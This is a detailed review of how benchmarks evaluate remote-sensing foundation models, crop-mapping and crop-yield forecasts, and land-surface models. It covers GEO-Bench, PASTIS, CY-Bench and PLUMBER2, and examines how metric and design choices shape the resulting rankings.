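Benchmarks select their datasets for different reasons. Lacoste and colleagues limited training sets to about 20,000 images because pretraining matters less when labels are plentiful. They also made the classes nearly equal in size so that people could not raise their scores with tricks for rare classes. Balanced classes make models easier to compare, but the scores are a weaker guide to performance on real landscapes, where some classes are rare. Marsocci and colleagues left out whole-image classification because one label for a large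 patch loses the spatial detail that most users need. Simumba and colleagues examined 35 candidate datasets in detail and kept 19 that had open licences, covered varied tasks and separated strong models from weak ones.

The datasets use different metrics, so both versions of GEO-Bench rescale the scores before averaging them:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest scores used for rescaling come from a fixed group of models on the same dataset. If those models range from 97% to 99% on an easy dataset, a gain of half a percentage point adds 0.25 to the normalised score. If they range from 30% to 70% on a harder one, a gain of four percentage points adds only 0.10. Rescaling exaggerates small differences on a nearly solved dataset, which is another reason to leave EuroSAT out.

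Both versions then use the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Suppose a model has normalised scores of 0.10, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 1.00 on eight datasets. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle four, 0.725. It would still be 0.725 if the lowest score fell to zero. This method keeps one odd result from deciding the ranking, but it can hide a complete failure on the task a user cares about.

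Simumba and colleagues therefore also rank models within nine overlapping groups of datasets, such as those with high-resolution images or images from several dates. No model leads in every group. Clay, a fairly small model pretrained on images from several satellites and aircraft, ranks first of 14 models on the general "core" group but ninth on classification. A version of DINOv3 pretrained on satellite images ranks first on images finer than 10 metres per pixel but 11th on tasks that need bands other than red, green and blue.

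### Do pretrained models beat ordinary networks?

Marsocci and colleagues compared 12 pretrained models with two networks they trained from scratch for each task. One was a UNet, a convolutional network that combines coarse and fine features to label every pixel. The other was a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and learns how they relate.

With all the training labels, the UNet was among the top two models on six of the 11 datasets, more than any other model. With only 10% of the labels, it was in the top two on two datasets, while CROMA, a model pretrained on radar and optical images, rose from two to six. The table gives the mean IoU, in percent, for four datasets:

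| Dataset | Best pretrained, all labels | UNet, all labels | Best pretrained, 10% of labels | UNet, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Billion Pixels (land cover, China) | 69.2 | 60.5 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
| DynamicEarthNet (land cover, global) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| Sen1Floods11 (floods, global) | 90.9 | 91.4 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| MADOS (marine pollution, global) | 67.6 | 54.8 | 32.4 | 24.3 |

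These figures favour the pretrained models in one respect, because for each dataset they show whichever of the 12 had the best test score. A user would have to choose a model without seeing those scores. Even so, on Five Billion Pixels with 10% of the labels, the transformer trained from scratch reached 56.5% and beat every pretrained model.

The comparison also favours the UNet because all its weights were trained, while the pretrained encoders stayed frozen. When Marsocci and colleagues fine-tuned some encoders, some scores rose and others fell. On Five Billion Pixels, RemoteCLIP fell from 69.2% to 55.6% while DOFA rose from about 43% to 63.7%, reversing their order. Simumba and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently helped, perhaps because they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model. In their comparison, freezing the encoders changed the order of more than 20% of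 model pairs.

Fine-tuning also matters when researchers compare satellite images with ordinary photographs for pretraining. In their 2021 experiments, Sumbul and colleagues reported an average F2 of 67.2% for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on BigEarthNet and 39.8% for one pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and concluded that ImageNet pretraining was a poor choice for satellite data. But they trained all the layers of the first network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and only the final layers of the second for ten epochs.

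Pretraining on photographs looks much better when researchers fine-tune the whole network. In GEO-Bench experiments using only red, green and blue bands, Lacoste and colleagues found that ResNets pretrained on satellite images did no better than ResNets with standard pretrained weights, mostly from ImageNet. In the core group of GEO-Bench-2, two large ConvNeXt networks pretrained on ImageNet came second and fourth of 14. A small ResNet-50, also pretrained on ImageNet, came last, so the pretraining data alone don't explain the ranking.

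Satellite pretraining has a clearer advantage when the task needs bands beyond red, green and blue. TerraMind, Prithvi and Clay, all pretrained on satellite data, took the top three places on those tasks in GEO-Bench-2. On burn scars and crop types, models that used all the bands did up to 10% better than models that used only red, green and blue.

More recent evidence also suggests that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. In their review *Earth Observation Foundation Models for Terrestrial Ecohydrology*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite work in which models generalised poorly to new places and a randomly initialised model stayed competitive when it had enough labels.

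### What happens in a new region

Marsocci and colleagues cite a survey of satellite-image datasets, only 25% of which covered the whole world. Europe accounted for 21%, North America for 18% and Africa for 5%. A high average score over many datasets can therefore be weak evidence of how well a model works in Africa.

An early benchmark for this problem was FMoW-WILDS, part of the *WILDS* collection by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021). It contains satellite images from around the world in 62 categories of buildings and land use. Models are trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The standard network correctly classified about 53% of the test images overall but only 32% of those from Africa, where it did worst of the five regions. The training data included some African images, so the result reflects later dates and sparse data rather than a continent the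 models had never seen.

The regional test by Marsocci and colleagues used Five Billion Pixels, which consists of images of Chinese cities from the Gaofen-2 satellite. They scored each model once on a test set without a regional gap and once on regions absent from the training data. The table gives the mean IoU in percent for nine of the 14 models:

| Model | Familiar regions | New regions | Rank, familiar | Rank, new |
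|---|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteCLIP | 69.2 | 36.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale-MAE | 67.2 | 34.9 | 2 | 3 |
| GFM-Swin | 67.2 | 35.4 | 3 | 2 |
| UNet, from scratch | 60.5 | 30.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision transformer, from scratch | 59.3 | 22.8 | 5 | 5 |
| S12-MoCo | 53.0 | 17.3 | 6 | 12 |
| CROMA | 51.8 | 18.4 | 8 | 8 |
| SatlasNet | 51.0 | 21.1 | 10 | 6 |
| SpectralGPT | 33.4 | 18.3 | 14 | 9 |

The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.78 for all 14 models, but only 0.17 for the nine outside the top five. Those nine score between 16.6% and 21.1% in the new regions, so their order depends on small differences.

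Pretraining did not always reduce how much a model's score fell in a new region. The UNet, which had no pretraining, lost 50% of its score, while the pretrained CROMA and S12-MoCo lost 65% and 67%. The three leading models lost 47% or 48%. All three had been pretrained on high-resolution images, which probably helped them on both tests, since Gaofen-2 images are also detailed.

Part of the drop may come from the metric. Five of the smaller classes in the training data do not occur in the new regions. If a model predicts one of them for even a single pixel, that class has an IoU of zero, which lowers any mean that includes it. The encoders were also frozen. Fine-tuning them reversed the order of RemoteCLIP and DOFA in the familiar regions and could change the order in the new ones.

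All the regions in this test are in China, so it does not directly test a move to another continent. The African test in *MMEarth-Bench* does, though not for land cover, and its result was similar, with the same leading group in a different order. Someone choosing a model for a country without labels can reasonably use a published ranking to draw up a shortlist. They will need some labels from that country to choose among the leaders or to find out how accurate the map will be.

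## What do crop-mapping and crop-yield benchmarks test?

Crop-mapping benchmarks test whether a model can identify the crop in a field from a year of satellite images. The most detailed ones are European, because European farmers report what they grow. Crop-yield benchmarks test whether a model can estimate a district's harvest per hectare. Current models are good at telling high-yielding districts from low-yielding ones, but poor at telling good years from bad.

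### A year of images for each field

A green field in a single satellite image could be wheat, barley or maize. Crops are easier to tell apart by when they green up and ripen. In much of Europe, winter wheat is green in April, when maize fields are still bare. By late August, farmers have harvested the wheat, but the maize is still green.

A common measure of greenness is the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), calculated from reflected near-infrared (NIR) and red light:

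NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

Leaves reflect near-infrared light and absorb red light, so a field that reflects 30% of the first and 10% of the second has an NDVI of 0.5. The documentation of CropHarvest, a global crop dataset, includes the values for one location. They are reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software:

| Feb 2020 | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan 2021 |
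|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The vegetation greens up by August and fades from November. The July value probably comes from a cloud that the processing failed to remove. Such a record has 18 values per month: NDVI, 11 Sentinel-2 bands, two radar measurements, temperature, rainfall, elevation and slope. The label marks the location as crop or non-crop and, in about a third of the records, adds a more specific class such as maize.

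Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu (2021), in *Panoptic Segmentation of Satellite Image Time Series with Convolutional Temporal Attention Networks*, measured how much crop mapping improves with images from many dates. Their network reached a mean IoU of 63.1% on French crops with images from the whole season, compared with 28.3% with a single cloudless image from August and 20.6% with one from May.

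### BreizhCrops and PASTIS

For *BreizhCrops*, Rußwurm, Pelletier and colleagues (2019) collected data on about 608,000 fields in Brittany, in north-west France. Each record contains one field's average reflectance in 13 Sentinel-2 bands on 51 or 102 dates in 2017. Each field has one of nine labels, including wheat, maize, rapeseed and two kinds of meadow. The team split the fields by department, a French administrative district, with two for training, one for validation and one (Morbihan) for testing. For the final scores, they retrained each model on the three departments other than Morbihan.

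The best model, a transformer, classified 80% of the Morbihan fields correctly, compared with 77% for a random forest. Accuracy fell to 59% and 53% respectively when every class counted equally, including rare ones such as sunflowers and nuts. The split prevents a model from relying on training labels from neighbouring fields, but all four departments have a similar mild climate and the data cover a single year.

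Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu's PASTIS dataset adds the task of finding the fields. It contains 2,433 image sequences from four regions of France, each covering a square 1.28 km wide on 38 to 61 dates between September 2018 and November 2019. Every pixel has one of 18 crop labels or a background label, and each of the 124,422 fields has its own outline. The dataset comes in five folds, with at least 1 km between images in different folds. This gap keeps neighbouring fields from being split between folds, but it is too small to test how a model performs in an unfamiliar farming region.

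In the original comparison of seven networks, the mean IoU for crop type ranged from 49.1% to 63.1%, the score of the new network, U-TAE. When Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu changed how U-TAE rescales its internal values, its score fell to 36.0%, a larger difference than any among the seven networks. They had also switched the rival networks to the better rescaling method, which raised those networks' scores. Otherwise, much of U-TAE's lead could have come from the rescaling alone.

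Separating individual fields proved harder than identifying crops. The usual metric, panoptic quality, multiplies the average IoU of the correctly found fields by the F1 score for finding them. U-TAE with an added field detector scored 81.5% for IoU and 53.2% for F1, with a panoptic quality of 43.8% averaged over classes. The first published scores were about three points lower because the code wrongly counted some predictions as false positives. Comparing a new model's score from the corrected code with the old figures would therefore overstate its improvement by about three points.

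### CropHarvest's small test tasks

Tseng, Zvonkov and colleagues (2021), in *CropHarvest*, combined 20 datasets into 90,480 labelled points from around the world. They defined three test tasks, each a yes-or-no question about a pixel. The last column of this table gives the F1 score of a model that always answers yes:

| Task | Test pixels | Correct answer is yes | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
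| Kenya: maize or not | 898 | 64.0% | 0.78 |
| Brazil: coffee or not | 682,559 | 25.5% | 0.41 |
| Togo: crop or not | 306 | 34.6% | 0.51 |

An F1 of 0.75 would therefore be worthless in Kenya and respectable in Brazil. The test sets are also less informative than they look. In Togo, even if the test points are independent, a model that is right 80% of the time could score four or five percentage points higher or lower by chance. The Brazilian test set is large because it includes every pixel in each test field, and pixels in the same coffee field are nearly alike.

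These tasks suit methods designed for very few labels. *Learning to predict crop type from heterogeneous sparse labels* tested a form of meta-learning called MAML, which trains a network on many small tasks to find starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task. In Togo, Kenya and Brazil, MAML did better than both ordinary pretraining and random starting weights.

### Why the labels are mostly European

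Farmers in the European Union declare the crop on each field when they apply for subsidies, which depend on what they grow. Government agencies check some of the declarations, and many countries publish the resulting maps without the farmers' names. BreizhCrops and PASTIS both use the French register, whose crop labels are more than 98% accurate according to the French payment agency. EuroCrops, a collection of such registers, covers 17 of the 27 member states, four of them only in part. France alone contributes 9.5 million fields.

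Most African countries have no comparable register, so someone has to visit the fields to record what is grown. Tseng and colleagues contrast the French register with a public dataset of 474 fields in one Kenyan county. *FLAIR-HUB* (2025), a land-cover and crop-mapping dataset, lists 8,937 fields for a survey in Ghana and 610,000 for BreizhCrops. In CropHarvest, the datasets for individual mainland African countries supply only 1,141 labels more specific than "crop" or "non-crop". Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, supplies 2,776, even though Tseng and colleagues kept at most 100 per crop from the French data.

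Global projects have the same gap. WorldCereal maps crops worldwide, but according to *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), the United States, Spain and Belgium provide 40% of its 1.3 million cropland labels. Its crop-type labels are even more concentrated. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) tested transfer between countries using the best public crop maps its authors could find, which came from eight countries, none of them African.

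Researchers can therefore test much finer distinctions in Europe than in Africa. A European benchmark can have more than 100 crop classes, while the Kenyan task only separates maize from everything else. Comparisons across continents also tend to drop local crops. *On the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Crop Type Mapping* (2024) reduced five datasets from five continents to maize, soybean, rice, wheat and "other", a class that would include staples such as cassava and teff. CropHarvest leaves out fields with several crops growing together, which are common on small African farms, so its scores are little evidence of how well models map such fields.

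### Transfer to another country or year

*EuroCropsML* (2024) uses the European registers to simulate a country with few labels. It contains 706,683 fields from Latvia, Estonia and Portugal in 2021, with 176 crop classes. Researchers pretrain a model on Latvia, or on Latvia and Portugal together, then fine-tune it on 1 to 500 Estonian fields per class or on all the Estonian training data. The Estonian test set has 35,182 fields. Nearly half of all Estonian fields are pasture or meadow, so a model that always predicted that class would be about 48% accurate.

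*Meta-learning For Few-Shot Time Series Crop Type Classification* (Reuss, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary pretraining, four meta-learning methods and a model trained only on Estonian fields. MAML and its close variants were slightly more accurate than the alternatives, but needed more computing and tuning. Every method had difficulty transferring what it learned between countries as different as Portugal and Estonia, even though adding Portugal to the pretraining data reduced the share of Estonian fields with crops missing from that data from about 10% to 2%.

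The results also differ from earlier ones on CropHarvest, where TIML, a version of MAML that also uses location, did best on average in Kenya, Brazil and Togo. Reuss and colleagues found no benefit from TIML in Estonia, but they had changed the method. They gave it the coordinates of each field instead of the region's centre and left out information on crop categories, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the benchmark. Still, doing best on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that a method will do best on the other.

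EuroCropsML also makes the task easier in one respect, because it sets aside 1,000 Estonian fields for validation even when a model has only one training field per class. By comparison, CropHarvest's Kenyan dataset with specific crop labels has 319 points in total.

Transfer to another year has been tested less, since BreizhCrops, PASTIS and EuroCropsML each cover a single season. It matters because farmers rotate their crops and a warm spring can shift the growth curve by weeks. The previous year's crop can help a model, because rotations often follow a pattern, but testing how well a model works in different weather requires labels from more than one season.

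### Forecasting yields with CY-Bench

Yield data cover Africa better than crop maps do, because many governments publish harvest statistics by district or province. *CY-Bench* (Kallenberg, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) combined such statistics for maize in 38 countries and wheat in 29. Most of the African figures come from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, a US-funded programme.

Each record describes one district in one season. The inputs are daily weather, soil moisture, satellite measures of greenness and fixed soil properties, averaged over the parts of the district where the crop grows. The target is the reported yield at the end of the season. To imitate a forecast, the benchmark cuts off the inputs at a chosen date, such as mid-season or 30 days before harvest.

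CY-Bench holds out whole years for testing because neighbouring districts usually share a drought, and a model trained on some of them could learn how bad that year was for the others. But the training data still include years after the test year, which a real forecaster would not have. Kallenberg, Paudel and colleagues accept this because many countries have short records, and suggest training only on earlier years where there are enough data.

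In *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (2026), Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues benchmarked AI yield forecasts for maize in 36 countries and wheat in 27. They tested each model by forward chaining over the last five years. They removed implausibly high yields but kept very low ones, which may be real crop failures.

Their two simplest baselines use only past yields. One predicts the district's average yield. The other extends the district's recent trend if a statistical test detects one, and otherwise predicts the average. A third baseline, LPJmL, simulates crop growth from weather and soil. They compared these baselines with three kinds of machine-learning models: those given monthly summaries of the inputs, neural networks given the daily data, and "tabular foundation models", which are pretrained on many unrelated tables.

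The best machine-learning model had a lower error than the best baseline in 26 of the 36 maize countries and 21 of the 27 wheat countries. The median reduction over all countries was 8.8% for maize and 11.9% for wheat. The comparison is somewhat biased towards machine learning, because it sets the best of as many as 16 models against the best of three baselines, both chosen by their test errors.

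### Why a good score can miss a drought

Suppose four districts of equal size normally yield 2, 4, 6 and 8 tonnes per hectare, and a drought cuts every yield by a quarter. A forecast of the normal yields still has a correlation of 1 with the actual yields across districts, but it overestimates the total harvest by a third. If the other four test years are normal, using this forecast every year gives an R² of 0.92 over all five years, although it contains no information about the drought.

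Holding out districts instead of years would make the problem even harder to see, because the model would train on other districts in the same drought. Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues separated the two abilities by calculating one correlation across districts within each year and another across years within each district. The table shows medians across countries for the trend baseline, LPJmL and the best model of each machine-learning type. NRMSE is the RMSE as a percentage of the average yield.

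| Crop | Model | NRMSE | Correlation across districts | Correlation across years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | Trend of past yields | 25.4 | 0.71 | −0.27 |
| Maize | LPJmL (crop simulation) | 34.1 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Maize | Random forest (monthly summaries) | 24.8 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Maize | TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 24.2 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Maize | Transformer (daily data) | 23.0 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
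| Wheat | Trend of past yields | 18.3 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| Wheat | LPJmL (crop simulation) | 23.5 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Wheat | XGBoost (monthly summaries) | 16.7 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Wheat | TabDPT (tabular foundation model) | 15.9 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Wheat | TST (daily data) | 19.5 | 0.77 | −0.05 |

The trend baseline uses no weather data, yet its NRMSE is close to that of the best models. Its correlations across years are negative partly because of how it is calculated. A bad year slightly lowers the average of past yields, but the next harvest usually recovers, so the forecast falls when the yield rises.

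The ranking of the models depends on what the forecast is for. The transformer has the lowest error for maize but tracks year-to-year changes in yield less well than the random forest. LPJmL has the highest error for wheat but tracks these changes best. All the correlations across years are uncertain because each uses only five seasons, and neighbouring districts with the same weather add little independent evidence.

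A third measure, the most relevant to drought warnings, pools every district's departures from its own average. The highest median correlation on this measure was 0.16 for maize and 0.18 for wheat, so the forecasts explain only about 3% of the variance in these departures.

The scores in the table also use data from the entire growing season. With data from only the first half, NRMSE was at most 1.5 percentage points worse in the median country, and Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues conclude that useful forecasts are possible by mid-season. That is plausible for forecasts of a district's usual yield, but TabICL's correlation across years for maize, 0.33 with the full season, was lower by a median of 0.12 at mid-season. This loss barely affects NRMSE because most of the variation in yield is between districts.

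Better models alone may not close the gap. CY-Bench has no data on irrigation, fertiliser, crop varieties, pests or disease, which few countries report by district. A model's inputs for two districts with the same rainfall and soil can therefore be nearly identical until late in the season, even if one district can irrigate through a drought and the other loses its crop.

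## Why do simple regressions beat many land-surface models?

At sites where instruments measure the exchange of heat between land and air, a linear regression on sunlight predicts that exchange better than most land-surface models. Researchers only partly know why. The models seem to divide energy incorrectly between warming the air and evaporating water, and the regression outperforms them most often during unusual combinations of weather.

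A land-surface model calculates what soil and plants do with the energy, water and carbon that reach them, usually for every half-hour. Weather and climate models depend on three of its outputs. Sensible heat is the energy that warms the air directly. Latent heat is the energy that leaves the surface with evaporated water. Net ecosystem exchange is the balance between the carbon dioxide that plants take up and what plants and soil release. Flux towers measure all three, along with the weather, so researchers can feed a tower's weather record into a land-surface model and compare the model's output with the measured fluxes.

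### What a regression from other sites can show

Suppose a land-surface model has an error of 40 W/m² at a forest tower and 60 W/m² at a savanna tower. We can't tell from these errors alone whether the model is worse at simulating savanna or the savanna site is harder to predict, perhaps because its instruments are noisier.

To build an empirical benchmark, researchers fit a statistical model to the weather and fluxes at many other towers, then use it to predict fluxes at the tower in question from the weather alone. If the statistical model's error is 25 W/m² in the forest and 65 W/m² in the savanna, the land-surface model is doing well in the savanna but has at least 15 W/m² of avoidable error in the forest, where the weather record evidently contained enough information for a better prediction. A better statistical model might exist, so the benchmark gives only a minimum for how accurate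 a model could be.

The benchmark has to be out-of-sample. A regression fitted to the savanna tower's own fluxes could learn that tower's quirks and instrument faults, which no land-surface model could be expected to predict. A regression fitted elsewhere will do badly at a strange or faulty site, and so sets a lower standard there. Land-surface models should do at least as well as the simplest regressions, because they track soil moisture and receive information those regressions lack, such as vegetation type.

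### PLUMBER and its follow-ups

*The plumbing of land surface models* (Best, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports PLUMBER, a comparison of 13 land-surface models with simple regressions at 20 flux towers. For sensible heat, every model did worse than a linear regression on incoming sunlight, and for latent heat, every model did worse than a regression on sunlight, air temperature and relative humidity. These results are averages over sites and standard metrics such as bias and correlation. The models did better on metrics for extremes and for the overall distribution of values, partly because regressions smooth out variation.

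In a follow-up with the same main title, *The Plumbing of Land Surface Models*, Haughton, Abramowitz and colleagues (2016) checked whether the data or the method had produced this result. A few odd sites or metrics might have dominated the averages, or the models might have done better over periods longer than half an hour. The regressions might also have had an unfair advantage because tower measurements often do not conserve energy, as land-surface models must. Haughton and colleagues ruled out several such explanations, including the last. They found that the models calculated the total energy available for the two heat fluxes reasonably well but divided it wrongly between them, and that all the models probably shared this fault. They could not trace this fault to a single cause.

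In *On the predictability of land surface fluxes from meteorological variables*, Haughton, Abramowitz and Pitman (2018) built stronger regressions using data from 61 towers. Adding wind speed improved predictions of all three fluxes. Adding current rainfall made them slightly worse. Average rainfall over the previous 10 to 90 days helped, especially for latent heat, probably because it indicates how wet the soil is.

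They then rescored the original 13 models. On the standard metrics for sensible heat, all of them still did worse than the sunlight regression. For latent heat, they consistently beat the three-variable regression that had beaten them in 2015. The new analysis used more training sites, only good-quality data, and fluxes corrected for missing energy, so the latent-heat result depends on such choices much more than the sensible-heat result does. Averaging the 13 models' predictions gave a better latent-heat estimate than nearly any single model, but for sensible heat the average did worse than most of the regressions. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, so the sensible-heat result fits the idea of a shared fault.

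### The ladder of benchmarks in PLUMBER2

Abramowitz, Ukkola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *On the predictability of turbulent fluxes from land*. Their version, PLUMBER2, used 170 towers and about 20 land models, including both the land-surface models inside weather and climate models and stand-alone ecosystem models. Each group ran its model with the measured weather, a satellite estimate of leaf area, and the default settings it would use in a global simulation.

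After the groups had finished, the organisers found that 16 sites had unrealistic rainfall records. Some had unmarked gaps, some apparently left out winter snow, and one seems to have reported inches as millimetres. The organisers dropped these sites and analysed the other 154.

For comparison, they built seven kinds of empirical model, each more elaborate than the last:

| Name | Inputs | Method |
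|---|---|---|
| 1lin | Sunlight | Linear regression |
| 2lin | Sunlight, air temperature | Linear regression |
| 3km27 | Sunlight, air temperature, relative humidity | A separate regression in each of 27 clusters |
| 6km729 | The same three, plus wind, rainfall and longwave radiation | A separate regression in each of 729 clusters |
| 6km729lag | The same six, plus average rainfall and temperature over three earlier periods of up to 90 days | As above |
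| RF | Current weather, carbon dioxide, leaf area | Random forest |
| LSTM | Weather, carbon dioxide, leaf area and fixed site attributes | Neural network with a memory |

Clustering lets linear regressions approximate a nonlinear relationship. For 3km27, an algorithm sorts all half-hours from the training sites into 27 groups with similar weather, enough for each combination of low, medium and high values of the three inputs (3³ = 27). Each group gets its own regression. To predict a new half-hour, the model finds the group with the most similar weather and applies that group's regression.

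The LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries information forward from one time step to the next, so it can learn something that works like soil moisture. Here it serves only as a benchmark, although other researchers build learned models of fluxes as products. Abramowitz and colleagues trained it on 167 sites at a time and tested it on the other three. They trained every other empirical model on 169 sites and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had predictions for every site.

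Comparing each empirical model with the next, more complex one shows how much each addition helps. For example, the gap between 6km729 and 6km729lag indicates how much a land model should gain from keeping track of soil moisture and temperature. More surprisingly, adding current rainfall made the random forest's predictions at new sites worse, so Abramowitz and colleagues left rainfall out.

### Why average ranks can mislead

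PLUMBER2 evaluates each flux at each site with seven metrics: average bias, error size, correlation, spread, the low and high ends of the distribution, and how far the predicted and observed distributions overlap. Comparing the models overall requires combining thousands of these values into one score per model. In the first PLUMBER, Best and colleagues ranked the models at each site and averaged the ranks.

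Abramowitz and colleagues show the trouble with this in an invented example, in which a land model and three benchmarks have the following biases in latent heat, in W/m²:

| Model | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Mean bias | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land model | 32 | 48 | 12 | 30.7 | 3.0 |
| Benchmark A | 30 | 47 | 52 | 43.0 | 2.7 |
| Benchmark B | 31 | 45 | 29 | 35.0 | 2.0 |
| Benchmark C | 29 | 46 | 85 | 53.3 | 2.3 |

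The land model has the lowest mean bias but the worst mean rank. It comes last at the first two sites by 1 W/m², and its large lead at the third site counts for no more than one first place. (The paper prints slightly different mean ranks, but the land model is last there too.)

PLUMBER2 replaces ranks with a normalised metric value, for which lower is better. In the dependent version, the range includes the land model itself:

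dNMV = (m − lowest of all four) / (highest of all four − lowest of all four)

Here m is the land model's value on a metric such as bias, and the four are the land model, 1lin, 3km27 and the LSTM. The result always lies between 0 and 1. The independent version takes its range only from the three benchmarks:

iNMV = (m − lowest benchmark) / (highest benchmark − lowest benchmark)

If the benchmarks have biases of 35, 28 and 25 W/m², a land model with a bias of 10 has an iNMV of (10 − 25)/10 = −1.5, and one with a bias of 50 has an iNMV of 2.5. A very bad result therefore raises the iNMV more than a slightly bad one. With the dNMV, any land model that does worse than all three benchmarks scores exactly 1, however much worse it is.

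Abramowitz and colleagues present these scores as a fix for the problem with ranks, but neither score fixes it in their own example. The land model still has the worst average of the four over the three sites on both scores, with a dNMV of 0.67 and an iNMV of 0.90. At the first two sites the benchmarks lie within 2 W/m² of each other, so being 1 W/m² worse than the worst benchmark adds 0.5 to the model's iNMV. At the third site the benchmarks span 56 W/m², so being 17 W/m² better than the best one subtracts only 0.30. A high iNMV therefore means that a model is far behind relative to the differences between the benchmarks, which may be small. The rescaled scores in *GEO-Bench* have the same weakness.

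### What PLUMBER2 found

The LSTM had the best average score of the three reference benchmarks on every flux. The land models did worst on sensible heat, whichever version of the score is used:

| Flux | Result with the dNMV | Land models within the benchmarks' range, with the iNMV |
|---|---|---|
| Latent heat | Half beat 3km27 | 40% |
| Sensible heat | 15 of 18 lose to 1lin | None |
| Net ecosystem exchange | 12 of 14 fall roughly between 1lin and 3km27 | 29% |

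CLM5, MATSIRO and Noah-MP, the three exceptions for sensible heat, no longer beat 1lin, the regression on sunlight, when the score doesn't cap the penalty for a bad result. When the iNMV is averaged over all the fluxes, no land model beats 1lin. As in the first PLUMBER, the land models did better on some metrics than others. They were strongest on the low end of the distribution and on overlap with the observed distribution, and weakest on correlation and error size. Land models built for weather and climate models did notably better than stand-alone ecosystem models.

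Such a failure could go unnoticed through decades of model development because common plots can hide it. Abramowitz and colleagues plotted the sunlight regression's predictions for one American site in three common ways: as an average daily cycle, a smoothed time series and a set of monthly averages. In all three plots, the regression looks like an excellent model. Sunlight drives so much of the daily and seasonal variation that almost any sensible model will follow the observed curves, so a close match by eye is weak evidence that a model's soil and plant processes are right.

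### Could the towers or the test be to blame?

At most flux towers, the measured sensible, latent and ground heat do not add up to the net incoming radiation. Land models have to balance this budget, while a regression can learn to predict the unbalanced measurements, which could give it an advantage. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a standard correction that scales up the sensible and latent heat fluxes, and trained separate benchmarks on the corrected data. The correction added 16 W/m² on average, or 23%, but hardly changed the land models' standing against the benchmarks.

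The correction may be faulty. A network trained on uncorrected latent heat predicted the corrected values better than one trained on the corrected values. Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that the correction to latent heat is wrong and that more of the missing energy may belong in sensible heat. Tower measurements are also less reliable when the air is still, but leaving out half-hours with wind speeds below 2 m/s did not help the land models either.

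Missing sources of water cannot be the main cause of the models' poor scores. At about 30% of the sites, more water evaporated than fell as rain or snow, which can happen when irrigation, groundwater or flow down a hillslope supplies extra water. Most land models have no way to represent this, yet the models did no worse at these sites than at others.

The lack of site calibration is a harder objection to answer. The land models used default settings for each broad type of vegetation, and even a perfect model could give poor results with the wrong settings. Abramowitz and colleagues reply that the models run this way in global simulations, and that the simpler regressions had no information about the vegetation or soil. This fairly defends the test as a measure of how well the models perform in ordinary use, but they accept that the test doesn't show whether the models' equations or settings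 are at fault.

The regressions also had a clear advantage because researchers fitted them to measured fluxes at 169 towers, while the land models had to use their default settings. A fairer comparison would tune each land model on the same 169 towers and test it on the remaining one. PLUMBER2 did not do this, so the size of the gap partly reflects how much fitting to tower data helps.

Site history matters mostly for carbon. A young forest recovering from fire or felling takes up more carbon than it releases, while an old one is closer to balance. The organisers had no detailed histories for most sites, so models that simulate carbon stocks started from a long run that brought uptake and release into balance. As expected, most land models underestimated the net uptake. The regressions had no site histories either, but their average uptake over all sites was within 0.35 µmol of carbon dioxide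 per square metre per second of the observed value. Abramowitz and colleagues infer that land models overstate the importance of history and leaf area. The inference about history is doubtful, because a regression trained on towers in many recovering forests will absorb the average effect of recovery without any record of it, whereas the land models were not trained on such data.

### The weather in which land models lose

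Developers can't tell from average scores what to fix. In *Land surface model underperformance tied to specific meteorological conditions*, Cranko Page, De Kauwe and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 16 million half-hours of data from 153 of the PLUMBER2 sites. They compared each of the 11 models designed for use in climate simulations with three of the strongest empirical models: 6km729lag, the random forest and the LSTM.

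A half-hour counted as a loss only if the land-surface model's error was larger than those of all three empirical models. The loss ratio is the percentage of half-hours in a given kind of weather that are losses. If all four models were equally good and their errors differed only by chance, each would have the largest error a quarter of the time, so the expected loss ratio would be 25%.

That chance level is probably somewhat too low. The three empirical models were trained on data from the same towers, so their errors are likely to be similar. If their errors were identical, an equally good land-surface model would lose half the time. A loss ratio of 35% is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but one of 90% is strong evidence if it is calculated from enough half-hours.

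To find out which weather caused the losses, Cranko Page and colleagues divided each of eight variables, including temperature, sunlight, humidity, wind and leaf area, into 50 equal intervals. They then mapped the loss ratio for air temperature paired with other variables. For sensible heat, the highest ratios lie around the edges of the maps, where the other variable is extreme for the temperature at the time, such as very dry air, strong wind, or unusually high or low longwave radiation from the sky. The pattern is similar in all 11 models. For latent heat, some edges have high loss ratios and others very low ones. For carbon, the models often do well at the edges.

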